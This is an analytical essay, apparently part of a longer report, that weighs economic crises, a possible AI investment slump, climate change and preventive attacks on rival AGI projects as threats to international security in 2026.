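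Laeven and Valencia compare a country's output after a crisis with its earlier trend. By this measure, the United States lost about 30% of a year's output, or about $14,000 per American. The true loss may be smaller, because the housing boom had inflated the trend.

The World Bank estimated in 2010 that 64 million more people would be in extreme poverty by the end of that year because of the financial crisis. The evidence on health is mixed. Aaron Reeves and colleagues linked the downturn to more than 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that American death rates fell most where unemployment rose most, by about 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, partly because the air was cleaner. A recession can therefore make millions of people poorer without raising the overall death rate, so it is hard to compare with a war by counting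 deaths.

The 2008 financial crisis also strained government budgets. American federal debt held by the public doubled from 35% of annual output in 2007 to 70% in 2012, and in 2010 Britain announced that it would cut defence spending by about 8% over four years.

### The outlook in late 2026

The largest shock to the world economy this year came from a war. Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* (2026) reports that Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade used to pass through the strait. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF expects oil to cost 41% more on average in 2026 than in 2025. The IMF estimated that the closure alone would have cut global growth by 0.9 percentage points,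 but other supplies, new routes and stored oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

The damage is much worse near the fighting. The IMF expects the economies of Kuwait, Iraq and Qatar to shrink by about 16% this year (Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026)). By comparison, the American economy shrank by about 4% after 2007.

The IMF forecasts global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, assuming that the strait reopens by March. If the war kept oil above $130 a barrel through the first quarter, growth in 2027 would be half a point lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). Trade conflict has done less harm than many feared. By April, court rulings and executive actions had brought American tariffs about 5.3 points below the level the IMF assumed six months earlier. The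 IMF forecasts that world trade will grow by 4.6% this year, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026).

Central bankers worry more about how little room governments have left to respond to a crisis. In 2008 most rich countries could borrow cheaply to rescue their banks. Now borrowing costs in several of them are near their highest in two decades, and the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that rising public debt makes governments less able to respond to the next shock. Banks generally look stronger than they did in 2008, though not all do. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that, in an IMF test of a severe downturn, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require,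 compared with 18% a year ago.

The IMF has underestimated the following year's growth in every annual forecast since 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Governments can't take their resilience for granted* (2026). But the IMF was far too optimistic in April 2008, so its forecasts are a poor guide to whether a crisis is coming.

### How an AI slump could spread

Investment in AI is one reason the energy shock has not done more damage, but regulators now fear it could cause the next crisis. Most of the money goes into data centres built by hyperscalers, the giant technology companies that rent out computing power. Most of these companies have spent more on AI this year than their businesses have brought in in cash, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on the European Central Bank (ECB). They borrow to make up the difference, and the Bank of England expects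 them to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). The IMF puts the share at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024.

Many of the deals are also circular. For example, a hyperscaler might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises in return to buy $20 billion of computing from it. The hyperscaler then borrows to build the data centre, and the promised sales reassure its lenders. If the developer's customers spend less than expected, the investment loses value, the promised sales do not arrive and the loan becomes harder to repay, all at once. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in 14 such deals since 2023, companies exchanged about $300 billion of investment and $650 billion of debt for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Much of the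 debt will also last longer than the chips it paid for.

Borrowing by investors would make a fall in share prices worse. A hedge fund with $20 million of its own might borrow $80 million and buy $100 million of AI shares. If the shares fell by 10%, the fund would have only $10 million of its own left. If its lenders let it borrow no more than four times its own money, it would have to sell $40 million of shares at once, which would push prices down further. Something similar happened in July 2026 to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI with borrowed money, according to Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader*.

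Banks have lent little to the industry directly. UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* gives the euro-area total as €24.3 billion, promised to 165 large companies. But the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that banks have strong links to investment funds and other lenders that could suffer large losses. Pension savers would lose money too. Vamvakidis and Wu add that pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers and hold investments they can't sell quickly, so in a panic many might try to sell the same assets at once.

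A partial test came in November 2026, when companies on America's Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week. Prices then recovered somewhat, and little of the trouble spread to other markets. Earlier that month, Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament that the hyperscalers' euro bonds had not noticeably raised governments' borrowing costs (Lagarde, 2026).

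The IMF has also modelled a much bigger slump, in which investors lose faith in AI's profits and investment falls sharply. World output would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower. IMF officials do not think this would cause a global recession. By comparison, world output in 2009 was about 4% below what the IMF had expected a year earlier. The losses could be larger than estimated if lenders panicked as they did in 2008. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said a crash need not spread because investors were funding the boom mostly with their own money, but that description of the funding is much less true a year later.

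### Lost jobs and frozen payments

AI could cause economic trouble even if it succeeds. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, called its effect on jobs "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless" (The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026)). She estimates that it will affect about 40% of jobs worldwide, including jobs it improves as well as jobs it eliminates. Georgieva (2026), *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, finds no apparent effect on overall employment so far, although in Asia and the Pacific employers' demand for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 10%. If many people did lose their jobs, governments would collect less tax just as more people needed help.

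A cyberattack could cause a crisis much faster. If hackers shut down a large payment system, companies could not pay their staff or suppliers. Customers locked out of their accounts might rush to withdraw their money once they got back in, and even a sound bank can run out of cash if enough people do so. AI helps attackers find weaknesses in software. Vamvakidis and Wu write that in more than 70% of the cases reported so far in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it. AI also helps defenders, and no cyberattack has yet caused a banking crisis.

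### The case that AI will make the world richer

Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point to global growth each year for the next decade. After ten years the world economy would be about 5% larger than without AI, a gain several times bigger than the loss in the IMF's slump scenario. Richer governments would also find it easier to pay their debts and prepare for other dangers.

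A crash would not necessarily stop AI from raising growth in the long run. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, yet the internet kept spreading. But investors can run out of money before a useful technology pays off, and the gains may go to only some countries. Xinhua reports that just 32 economies now account for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April. So even someone who expects AI to raise long-run growth has a reason to worry about a crisis in the next two years.

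### From the Depression to war

Economic crisis would rank much higher among threats to international security if it led to war, and the 1930s are the main reason to think it can. Unemployment in Germany reached about six million in 1932, and the Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found that the Nazi vote grew more in places that depended on Danatbank, a large bank that failed in 1931, so the crisis probably helped Hitler win votes. Japan's exports had also collapsed by the time its army seized Manchuria in 1931, partly for the region's raw materials.

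But the Depression was about as deep in the United States as in Germany, and Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt. Germany was close to full employment when it invaded Poland in 1939. The Depression helped bring Hitler, who wanted war, to power, but it did not trigger the war.

Financial crises still tend to help extremists. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied elections in 20 rich countries since 1870 and found that far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, for example from 10% to 13%. They found no similar effect after ordinary recessions. Gains of this size are far from enough to start a war, though a nationalist government may be less willing to compromise in a dispute.

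Some political scientists argue that leaders start wars to distract people from trouble at home. The usual example is Argentina, whose military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during a recession with very high inflation. But statistical studies have produced conflicting results on whether this happens often. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that prosperity makes leaders more confident of winning. The political scientist Joshua Goldstein found that the great powers' worst wars tended to follow long periods of growth, when they could afford to fight.

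The evidence linking economic decline to civil war is stronger, although later researchers have questioned it. Edward Miguel and colleagues studied 41 African countries and found that a five-percentage-point drop in economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by about half. Outside powers could then back opposing sides, as they often have.

The great majority of recessions do not lead to war between states. None of the five global downturns since 1970 led to a great-power war, though five cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. Even if each had carried a 5% chance of such a war, the chance of avoiding one in all five would have been 77%. War can also cause economic crisis, as the war with Iran caused the energy shock in 2026. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) found that the economic damage from conflicts lasts well beyond the fighting.

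### Chips as a weapon

States can also do economic harm on purpose, and experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked such confrontation first among the risks for 2026. In October 2022 the United States banned selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. American officials said China could use the chips to develop weapons. But developers also use the same chips to train medical and commercial AI, so Beijing can reasonably see the ban as an attempt to hold back its whole economy. Both governments have since tightened and loosened their restrictions, and China has limited exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and missiles.

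A similar policy preceded war in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply in July after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had perhaps two years of reserves. Its leaders chose to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December to keep the American fleet from stopping them. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade keeps the peace while a state expects the trade to continue, but can push the state towards war if it expects to lose something it cannot do without.

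China is less vulnerable to losing the newest chips than Japan was to losing oil, because an army can keep fighting without the newest chips but can't move without oil. China can also make its own chips, though not yet the best. Economic pressure can also replace fighting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves but did not send troops.

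Chip controls would be more dangerous if China's leaders came to believe that advanced AI would decide who dominates militarily. They would then see a ban as a way to make China permanently weaker, which in Fearon's theory can be a reason to fight early. A war over Taiwan could also bring on the AI slump that regulators fear, along with much worse harm, because Taiwan and South Korea provide almost two-thirds of the recent increase in trade in computing hardware (Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026)).

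## The view that climate change should come first

Economies usually recover from a crisis within a few years, but much of the damage from climate change will last for centuries. People who put climate change first also point out that it is already killing people, that each year's emissions make it worse, and that scientists understand it far better than anyone understands how AI might start a war.

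Scientists have known the basic physics of global warming for more than a century. Sunlight warms the ground, and carbon dioxide in the air traps some of the heat that would otherwise escape into space. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections that climate models produced between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for wrong guesses about future emissions. Nobody can check forecasts of an AI-triggered world war this way, because there has never been one.

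### Warming so far, and how much more to expect

The UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) that the first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. Part of that heat came from El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that comes and goes. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster (2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C by 2025 and finds that it is growing by about 0.27°C a decade.

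In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The world is now certain to pass 1.5°C, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest Emissions Gap Report, as summarised in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. It would be 2.6°C if governments kept their latest pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also met their long-term net-zero targets.

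Waiting five years to cut carbon dioxide emissions from today's level would add about 0.1°C to peak warming. On the best path in the UN report, warming would still peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires cutting emissions by 45% by 2035, whereas current pledges would cut them by 11–15%. It also requires removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, about eight years' worth of emissions, and nobody knows whether that is feasible.

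The outlook is slightly worse than a year ago, partly because the United States has left the Paris Agreement, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. But in 2015 the same UN agency projected around 3–3.5°C of warming, so climate policy and cheaper clean energy seem to have already prevented some of it.

### Deaths and economic damage

Heatwaves, droughts and wildfires caused more than 30,000 excess deaths in Europe in 2026, according to preliminary estimates in the WMO update, and a glacier collapse and floods in Nepal killed more than 1,300 people in August (Qazinform's *2026 set to rank among 4 warmest years on record, WMO says* (2026)). Worldwide, heat killed about 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, according to the *Lancet* Countdown, an international group of health researchers.

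Many of the people who die from heat would have died even without climate change. Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues studied 43 countries and attributed 37% of heat deaths there to human-caused warming. If that share held everywhere, climate change would be killing about 200,000 people a year through heat alone. That is more than the roughly 129,000 who died in battle in 2024, and about 36 times as many as terrorists killed in 2025.

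Warming also prevents some deaths from cold, which kills far more people than heat does. Qi Zhao and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2019 the share of deaths linked to cold fell by more than the share linked to heat rose. Warming may therefore not have raised the total number of temperature-related deaths so far. This is unlikely to last as the hottest places get hotter, and that total leaves out deaths from floods, failed harvests and disease. The death toll from climate change is much less certain than the warming itself.

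Estimates of the economic damage vary even more. Rebecca Newman and Ilan Noy calculated that climate change added about $143 billion a year to the cost of extreme weather between 2000 and 2019. Nearly two-thirds of that was the value they placed on lives lost. Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus estimate that 3°C of warming would make world output about 3% smaller than it would otherwise be. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that each degree would cut it by 12%. At that rate, a rise from today's 1.4°C of warming to 2.8°C would cut output by about 17%.

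Much of the gap comes from differences in method. Older studies mostly compared hot and cool years within each country, whereas Bilal and Känzig used global temperature, which they found to be more closely tied to extreme weather. In December 2025 the journal *Nature* retracted a study with one prominent high estimate, a 19% loss of income by mid-century, after critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the result.

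All these figures compare the future economy with a hypothetical richer one, so people in 2100 could still be better off than people today. But even the lowest estimate exceeds the 1.1% of world output that the IMF expects an AI slump to cost, and the climate loss would recur every year.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if the temperature stops rising. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it faster. Past a certain point the melting would continue until most of the ice was gone.

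Scientists are confident that such thresholds exist but much less sure where they are. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the research in 2022 and put Greenland's threshold at about 1.5°C, though it could be anywhere from 0.8°C to 3°C. They gave a similar figure for West Antarctica. Greenland's ice would take at least 1,000 years to melt and raise sea level by about seven metres.

Scientists are even less sure about the Atlantic currents that carry warm water towards northern Europe. Armstrong McKay and colleagues' best estimate was that the currents would collapse at 4°C of warming, with a range of 1.4–8°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, had "medium confidence" that the currents would not collapse suddenly this century. Two years later Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used old records of sea temperature to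 predict a collapse around the middle of the century, but other scientists doubted that the records could support a date. Tropical coral reefs may be the closest to their threshold. About 160 scientists concluded in 2025 that the reefs were already passing it, which some coral specialists thought premature.

Some changes are irreversible even if no tipping point is crossed. The oceans hold about 90% of the extra heat, and WMO says their warming will last for centuries to millennia, according to National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026). A UN report quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* says that for people on low-lying islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

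### The failure in Antalya

Governments failed to agree on the "Antalya pact", the main political statement of COP31, the annual UN climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the final draft because it did not clearly call for less use of fossil fuels. Vasilopoulos writes in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that the conference was the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overarching agreement, and names Russia and a group of Arab states as the main opponents of mentioning fossil fuels. The United States did not attend.

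Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) say in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that many developing countries would have accepted the pact, despite its weak funding promises, if the EU had not threatened to walk out. Turkish officials said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels taken from earlier agreements, but the EU then objected to passages on trade (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

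The conference settled 36 smaller matters, and about 80 countries signed up to a goal that by 2035 electricity should supply 35% of the energy people use. But governments could not agree on how to measure progress on an earlier promise to triple the money for adapting to climate change, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports.

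The failure of the Antalya talks gives people who put climate change first a reason for urgency. But the delegates had already spent two weeks on nothing but climate change. They failed because countries that sell oil and countries that fear rising seas want different things, and giving climate change a higher priority would not remove that conflict. Australia's Chris Bowen, who led the negotiations, blamed "the most complicated and fraught geopolitical environment in living memory". If he is right, reducing the rivalry between the great powers would also help the climate.

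### Does a hotter world fight more?

Climate change would matter more to international security if it caused wars between countries, but nearly all the evidence concerns violence within them. For example, a drought can ruin a harvest and leave young farmers with so little income that joining a militia seems worthwhile.

The best-known assessment is *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, which Katharine Mach and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2019. It reports the judgements of 11 experts who had often disagreed in print, including James Fearon. Their best estimates of the share of armed conflict risk within countries that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%. All considered poverty, weak government and a recent history of violence more important. They gave a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk, and a 26% chance for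 4°C. In 2022 the IPCC also called the effect so far small and the statistical link weak.

Some researchers find a stronger effect. Solomon Hsiang and colleagues combined 60 studies in 2013 and found that unusual heat or extreme rainfall raised the frequency of conflict between groups by about 14%. Halvard Buhaug and colleagues replied that the studies were too different to combine and that the selection favoured positive results. Researchers also disagree about individual cases such as Syria, which suffered a severe drought before its civil war began in 2011. Colin Kelley and colleagues calculated that climate change had made such a drought two to three times as likely, and argued that it had driven farming families into crowded cities. Jan Selby and colleagues found little evidence that those migrants contributed much to the uprising.

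States fight one another over the climate much less often. Researchers at Oregon State University recorded 1,831 dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. About two-thirds were cooperative, and none was a formal declaration of war over water. India and Pakistan could become an exception. After the Pahalgam attack in April 2025, India suspended the treaty under which they share the Indus and its tributaries, and Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war.

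No one has shown that global warming caused a great-power war. David Zhang and colleagues found that wars were more common in the colder periods between 1400 and 1900, apparently because harvests failed, but a modern great power can import grain. Climate change is more likely to contribute by causing smaller wars that great powers then join. In Kempkey and colleagues' model of regional wars, climate change would mainly raise the number of wars, whereas they expect AI to make great powers more likely to join and the fighting more likely to escalate. With the invented numbers used earlier, 10% more regional wars would raise the risk of a great-power war over a decade from 1% to 1.1%.

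### Why climate change and war are hard to compare

A world war that killed 100 million people and had a 0.2% chance each year would kill 200,000 people a year on average, about as many as climate change may be killing through heat. But heat deaths appear in the statistics every summer, while deaths from the war, like those from a large biological attack, probably would not for decades. How much weight to give a certain harm against an unlikely one of the same average size depends partly on values.

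Climate change can also be partly prevented. If a country cuts its emissions by half, it prevents roughly half the warming it would have caused, even if other countries do nothing. A war usually either happens or doesn't, and a government that prevents one may never know that it did. Climate damage builds up over decades, which is why experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum rank extreme weather higher over ten years than over two.

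The case for putting climate change first is therefore strongest if "immediate" means harm that is already happening or that people must act now to prevent, and weakest if it means harm that could kill tens of millions of people within the next two years.

### AI's electricity use and what it could save

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or roughly 1.7% of the world's total. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects they will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, or about 3%. These figures include ordinary computing such as email and video, although AI accounts for most of the growth.

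The local effects can be much greater. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In 2025, emissions rose by more in the United States than in any other country. Daily Sabah attributes the rise to higher electricity demand and a return to coal. Data centres are only one source of that demand, but they make old coal plants harder to close.

AI could also reduce emissions, for instance by matching the supply of wind power to demand or by finding leaks in gas pipelines. In 2025 the IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI tools could prevent about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year by 2035, three to five times the 300–500 million tonnes it expected data centres to cause by then. But most of these savings are still hypothetical, while data centres are already using the electricity. The IEA also warned that the tools might not be widely used, and that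 cheaper energy might lead people to use more of it.

The research benefits are easier to see. AI can improve weather forecasts, which help people live with warming but don't slow it. The European weather centre's AI model, in daily use since 2025, is more accurate than its conventional model on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. In summer 2025, India sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, who could use them to decide when to plant.

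### Does worry about AI crowd out worry about the climate?

Some critics say warnings about AI distract people from climate change. This idea has some support in psychology. Researchers have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear pushes out an old one.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a hard test of this idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the first lockdown had begun, and found that their concern about climate change had not fallen. Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, are more relevant to AI. Participants who read about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about that threat, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whether participants became less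 worried about the climate.

News space is more limited than people's capacity to worry, because a front page has only so much room. Newspaper coverage of climate change has fallen since 2021, according to University of Colorado researchers who track it. But the fall began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and war and inflation were competing for the same space.

There is better evidence that AI competes with climate goals for electricity and for companies' commitment. Google, which aimed to reach net-zero emissions by 2030, reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen 48% since 2019, largely because of its data centres and suppliers. That increase came from building AI, and would have happened even if nobody had warned about its dangers. Many of those who give such warnings want the AI race to slow down, which would probably reduce the demand for electricity.

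## Would a government attack to stop a rival's AI?

Terrorist attacks, recessions and heatwaves happen every year, but no government has openly attacked another to stop it from developing AI. The argument that the AI race could lead to war depends on whether a government would do so. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that states would at least use sabotage. Researchers at RAND, who have written more about the question than anyone else, mostly doubt that states would go to war.

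### When the pressure to attack is greatest

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The danger depends on four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from their study:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
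- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- what each of them would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first.

The variables currently favour restraint between the United States and China. Some American officials expect a decisive shift, but there is little sign that Chinese leaders do. Missile strikes might not stop a large AI industry, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Both prepare for a war over Taiwan, but neither treats one as certain. China might also prefer to let American companies do the expensive research first and then copy it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out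 that this strategy would make an attack counterproductive and spying a priority.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this finding but refers to "preventive attacks" instead of "preventive war", which could include sabotage short of war.

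If American companies reach AGI first, the United States could be more likely than China to attack a rival's project. A state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose, and the AI might help it disable the rival's project. The more common worry is that a desperate China will strike at an American project.

The United States held a similar monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Some prominent people wanted it to attack the Soviet Union during that time, but President Truman never ordered an attack. The decision may have seemed less urgent than it was, because American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953.

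Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma. It seems wrong not to tell officials how powerful AI may become, but the officials who believe it are the most likely to consider an attack.

### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

The best evidence comes from attempts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. In September 2007 they destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert. Iran's enemies used almost every method on Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder. The Stuxnet worm wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, assassins killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

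The results were mixed. Syria never rebuilt its reactor. It did not retaliate either, perhaps because Israel said nothing officially for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to deny that he had lost anything important. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much more determined weapons programme, which ended only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months after the bombing there.

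None of these three countries had nuclear weapons. China's programme, which two stronger powers thought about attacking, shows what can hold a government back.

In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev was not interested. The following year Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a few Chinese bombs would barely change the balance of power in Asia and that an attack would only delay them. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

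By 1969 China had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them. After deadly clashes on the Soviet–Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviets seriously planned to attack or wanted to frighten China into talks. Talks began that autumn, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

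Iraq is a partial exception to the rule that states do not attack nuclear powers' programmes. In 1991 it fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor, although Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons. But the Gulf War was already under way, and the missiles did no serious damage.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked nuclear programmes, or considered it, between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the country building the bomb before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy clashed with theirs. All three conditions hold for the United States and China. But China can now destroy American cities, which it could not do in 1964.

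Nuclear programmes also gave attackers a rough deadline, such as the start-up of a reactor or the first test of a bomb. AI has no equivalent, because a model does not become dangerous on a particular day, and outsiders might not notice if it did.

### How sure would a leader have to be?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why nuclear weapons matter so much. Suppose a leader thinks domination by a rival with superintelligence would be a loss of 50, and an attack would have a 50% chance of preventing it. If the probability that the rival builds superintelligence is p, attacking reduces the expected loss by 50 × 0.5 × p = 25p.

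If the rival has no nuclear weapons, the attacker might lose only 1, so the attack is worthwhile if p is above 1/25, or 4%. If the rival has nuclear weapons, and there is a 10% chance that the attack leads to a nuclear war with a loss of 100, the average loss rises to 11. The leader would then have to think the breakthrough at least 44% likely.

If the rival spread out its computers so that an attack had only a 20% chance of working, the attack would save the government at most 10. That is less than the government would lose by attacking, so an attack would be a mistake even if the breakthrough were certain.

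Believing that war is inevitable, by contrast, makes a leader more willing to attack. If the leader thought there was a 6% chance of nuclear war even without an attack, attacking would add only four percentage points. With the original 50% chance of success, the extra expected loss would be 5, and the leader would attack if the breakthrough seemed more than 20% likely.

A real leader would have to guess all these numbers. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that this uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger they cannot measure.

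### What the CNAS report proposes

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Its executive summary recommends that officials rehearse how, and at what point, Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China builds it first. It also recommends talking to China about AI. News stories soon said that Stokes wanted to bomb China, but the executive summary does not mention bombing.

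Stokes raises strikes as the last of several options. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", whereas missiles and bombs would "carry the most escalation risk". He wants the government to take strikes seriously as a contingency, though TechRadar's headline presents them as advice. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he said agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

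William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to strike China's data centres because of what it might one day do with them. *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also warned that once a country can call a rival's computers or power grid a strategic threat, no country's are safe. TechRadar objected that, by the same reasoning, China could claim a right to bomb American data centres.

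The case for a strike is also difficult to reconcile with the rest of the CNAS report, which concludes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which would not always work. If so, it is hard to see why preventing AGI would be worth a war with a nuclear power. The report adds that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, so a president might never know when to intervene.

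Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that, on the battlefield, AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make it difficult to defeat a great power decisively. If policymakers accept this, preventive attacks should be unlikely.

### Data centres in the war with Iran

A government has already attacked data centres, though for a different reason. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar says the strikes knocked some American military systems offline.

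The strikes suggest that armed forces now regard commercial computing as a military target, and that a country much weaker than the United States can hit it. Data centres would therefore be likely targets if China and the United States went to war. But the strikes are little evidence of whether such a war would begin with an attack on a data centre. Iran was already at war, so it was not deciding whether to start one. The data centres were in countries without nuclear weapons. They housed computers that Amazon rents to customers, not a project to build superintelligence, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to prevent an AI breakthrough.

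### Objections to mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of sabotage will stop states from making a bid for superintelligence. The most detailed criticism comes from Michael Mazarr of RAND, who argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that governments would not know when to carry out the threat. No obvious point separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, and intelligence about a rival's laboratories is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other almost obsessively, and he fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

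A government could set its own red line, for example at a certain amount of computing power. But Mueller warns that if the line is precise, the rival knows how far it can safely go. Better AI methods might also let the rival build a dangerous system without crossing the line.

Mazarr also doubts the threat is believable. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to bombing but a weaker one to hacking, because a saboteur who corrupted one important training run would not need to reach hundreds of sites.

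Hacking might not achieve much, however. Developers keep backups, and a finished model is a set of files that they can copy to another building. An attack that destroyed every computer in a data centre would leave the researchers' knowledge intact. It might delay the rival by a few months and, as in Iraq after 1981, convince its leaders to work harder and in secret.

The threat of an attack could even speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the attack. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the advantage of being first gives each side an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the other does.

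It is also unclear whom the threat would deter. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, although it says Washington would probably take more control if China began sabotaging those companies.

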